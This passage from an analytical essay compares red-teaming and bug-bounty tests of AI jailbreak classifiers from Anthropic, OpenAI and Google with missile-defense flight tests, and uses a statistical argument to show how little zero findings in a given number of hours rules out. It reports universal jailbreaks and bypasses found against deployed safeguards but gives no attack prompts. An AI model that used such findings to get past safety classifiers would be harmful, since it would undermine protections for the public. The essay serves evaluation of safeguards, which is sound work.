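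*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested the later design, which uses less compute. Red teamers made about 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours. No attack drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions, but Anthropic counted one as a high-risk vulnerability. Eight complete answers is a demanding standard for an attacker, so Anthropic could meet its goal even if some harmful answers got through.

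When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Anthropic used that term for any method that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. Outside red-teaming companies hadn't found one for long, multi-step tasks either. The UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one during a brief initial period of testing but didn't complete it in that time. The institute's result is probably the most informative of the three, because a skilled team made progress quickly.

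The bypass that Amazon reported two days after the launch showed that a serious, accurately reported test can still miss a weakness that another team soon finds. It didn't contradict the bounty's results, because Anthropic never described the bypass as universal. At the launch, Anthropic had written that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make the remaining ones take enough time and effort that they could be caught before anyone used them widely.

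OpenAI has run similar tests. In July 2025 it offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry. That September it said the UK AI Security Institute had sent more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI had given the institute unreleased versions of the safeguards and access to the monitoring system's reasoning, which is close to the inside knowledge that JASON wanted red teams to have. The testing led to repairs, including further training for the classifiers.

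Independent test results on OpenAI's newer models can quickly become outdated. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted FAR.AI's automated toolkit, but FAR.AI's researchers reported a universal jailbreak within a week.

Google's most detailed public evidence concerns the probes that read a model's activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes tests on requests related to cyberattacks, including long inputs, conversations with several turns, a fixed set of known jailbreaks and an attacker that adapts. Existing probes had trouble with inputs much longer than those they were trained on. A new design helped with length, but the probes also needed varied training examples to do well on the other tests. These experiments are good evidence about which detectors generalize, but they don't measure how long a determined person would need to beat the whole product. FAR.AI's low cost estimate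 for Gemini 3.1 Pro comes closer to measuring that.

### What a number of hours can show

If testers find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of λ per hour, independently of one another, the chance that they find none in T hours is

e^(−λT)

When the rate λ is 3/T per hour, a search of T hours has about a 5% chance of finding nothing. A search that finds nothing can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 3/T per hour.

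| Test | Approximate hours | Universal jailbreaks found | Highest rate the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Constitutional Classifiers (prototype) | 3,000 | 0 | 1 per 1,000 hours |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 1,700 | 0 (full answers to all eight questions) | 1 per 570 hours |
| Claude Fable 5 bug bounty | 1,000 | 0 | 1 per 330 hours |

Finding no universal jailbreaks in 3,000 hours of testing is compatible with finding three or four in the 3,700 hours of the public challenge, even if Anthropic hadn't changed the classifier, so the one that participants found should not have surprised anybody.

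A thousand hours is about six months of full-time work for one person, or two and a half weeks for a group of ten. That is a real obstacle for an amateur, but a state could do it as a small project. The calculation treats all hours as equal. An afternoon of trying well-known tricks adds little, while an expert who has just found a promising approach may be much closer to success than the average rate suggests. Additional hours can also add less if many testers try the same ideas.

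The bounty's results apply only to the system that people attacked. When Anthropic replaced Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier after the June shutdown, the bounty's 1,000 hours of testing became evidence mainly about the old classifier. The new one may well have been stronger against every kind of attack, but retraining can also introduce weaknesses. A developer who updates a classifier every month would need to test it nearly as often, which is affordable for software.

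As far as the public record shows, midcourse defense has never been tested against realistic decoys. T is therefore 0 in the same formula, and the data don't rule out any failure rate.

### Fixed tests and opponents who adapt

In a midcourse test, the Missile Defense Agency designs the target and the decoys, picks the launch time, and programs the kill vehicle with what to expect. The nearest equivalent for a classifier would be to test it on the same ten prompts it was trained on. This would show developers whether the software ran, but very little about how it would handle a prompt disguised in a new way.

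The tests at Fable 5's launch ranged from fixed to adaptive. In one set, Anthropic gave the model hacking tasks with the classifiers switched on. The model made no progress, but nobody was trying to evade the safeguards. An outside partner sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. The jailbreaks made this test harder, but the list was fixed, and a developer can train against any technique that is already public.

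In a third test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task, and could restart or go back whenever the classifier blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. The tasks were mostly simple and sometimes only mildly harmful, so a success would not necessarily have meant much for a real attack. But unlike a decoy balloon, the attacker could learn from each block. An adaptive test can also cover combinations that its designers never thought of, which a fixed list cannot.

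Even when attackers can adapt, the company chooses the questions, the participants, the prizes and the definition of success. A test with eight questions about chemical weapons doesn't measure how well a classifier protects against cyberattacks. People with a valuable jailbreak may keep it or sell it elsewhere if the prize is too small, and those most capable of misusing a model are unlikely to sign up. But invited testers presumably don't have to worry that the company will close their accounts after a few blocked requests, so in that respect a bounty may be easier than a real attack.

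Classifiers have been tested far more times than midcourse interceptors. In Northrop Grumman's *A First and Last Flight Test*, Tim Barron, an engineer on the interceptor, said of the flight tests that "we only get one shot to get it right". A tester who fails against a classifier can try again within seconds. The newer Constitutional Classifiers faced 198,000 attempts, nearly 10,000 for each of the 20 midcourse flight tests. Many of those attempts must have been small changes to the same idea, so they aren't all independent evidence, but even a thousand distinct ideas would be a much broader test than 20 flights.

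Barron noted that nobody has yet needed to use the midcourse system against a real attack, so flight tests remain its most realistic trial. The regional systems have faced real attacks, and DOT&E says the Missile Defense Agency's analysis of them has been highly valuable, leading to better software and showing which features future tests should include. Those attacks provide little evidence about whether a system can tell a long-range warhead from decoys in space, but they did test the defenses against missiles that the agency hadn't designed itself.

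Daily use provides very good evidence about a classifier's false positives, since honest users complain and the company can inspect a sample of the conversations it blocked. Misses are much harder to count because successful attackers keep quiet. A month without known misuse could mean that the classifier stopped every attempt, that nobody skilled tried, or that somebody succeeded undetected.

Evaluators also need access to the data. Ukraine has used Patriot missile defenses for years, but DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, couldn't assess the system's performance there because it didn't have the Army's records. AI companies hold the equivalent records for their classifiers, and outsiders mostly have to rely on the figures the companies choose to publish.
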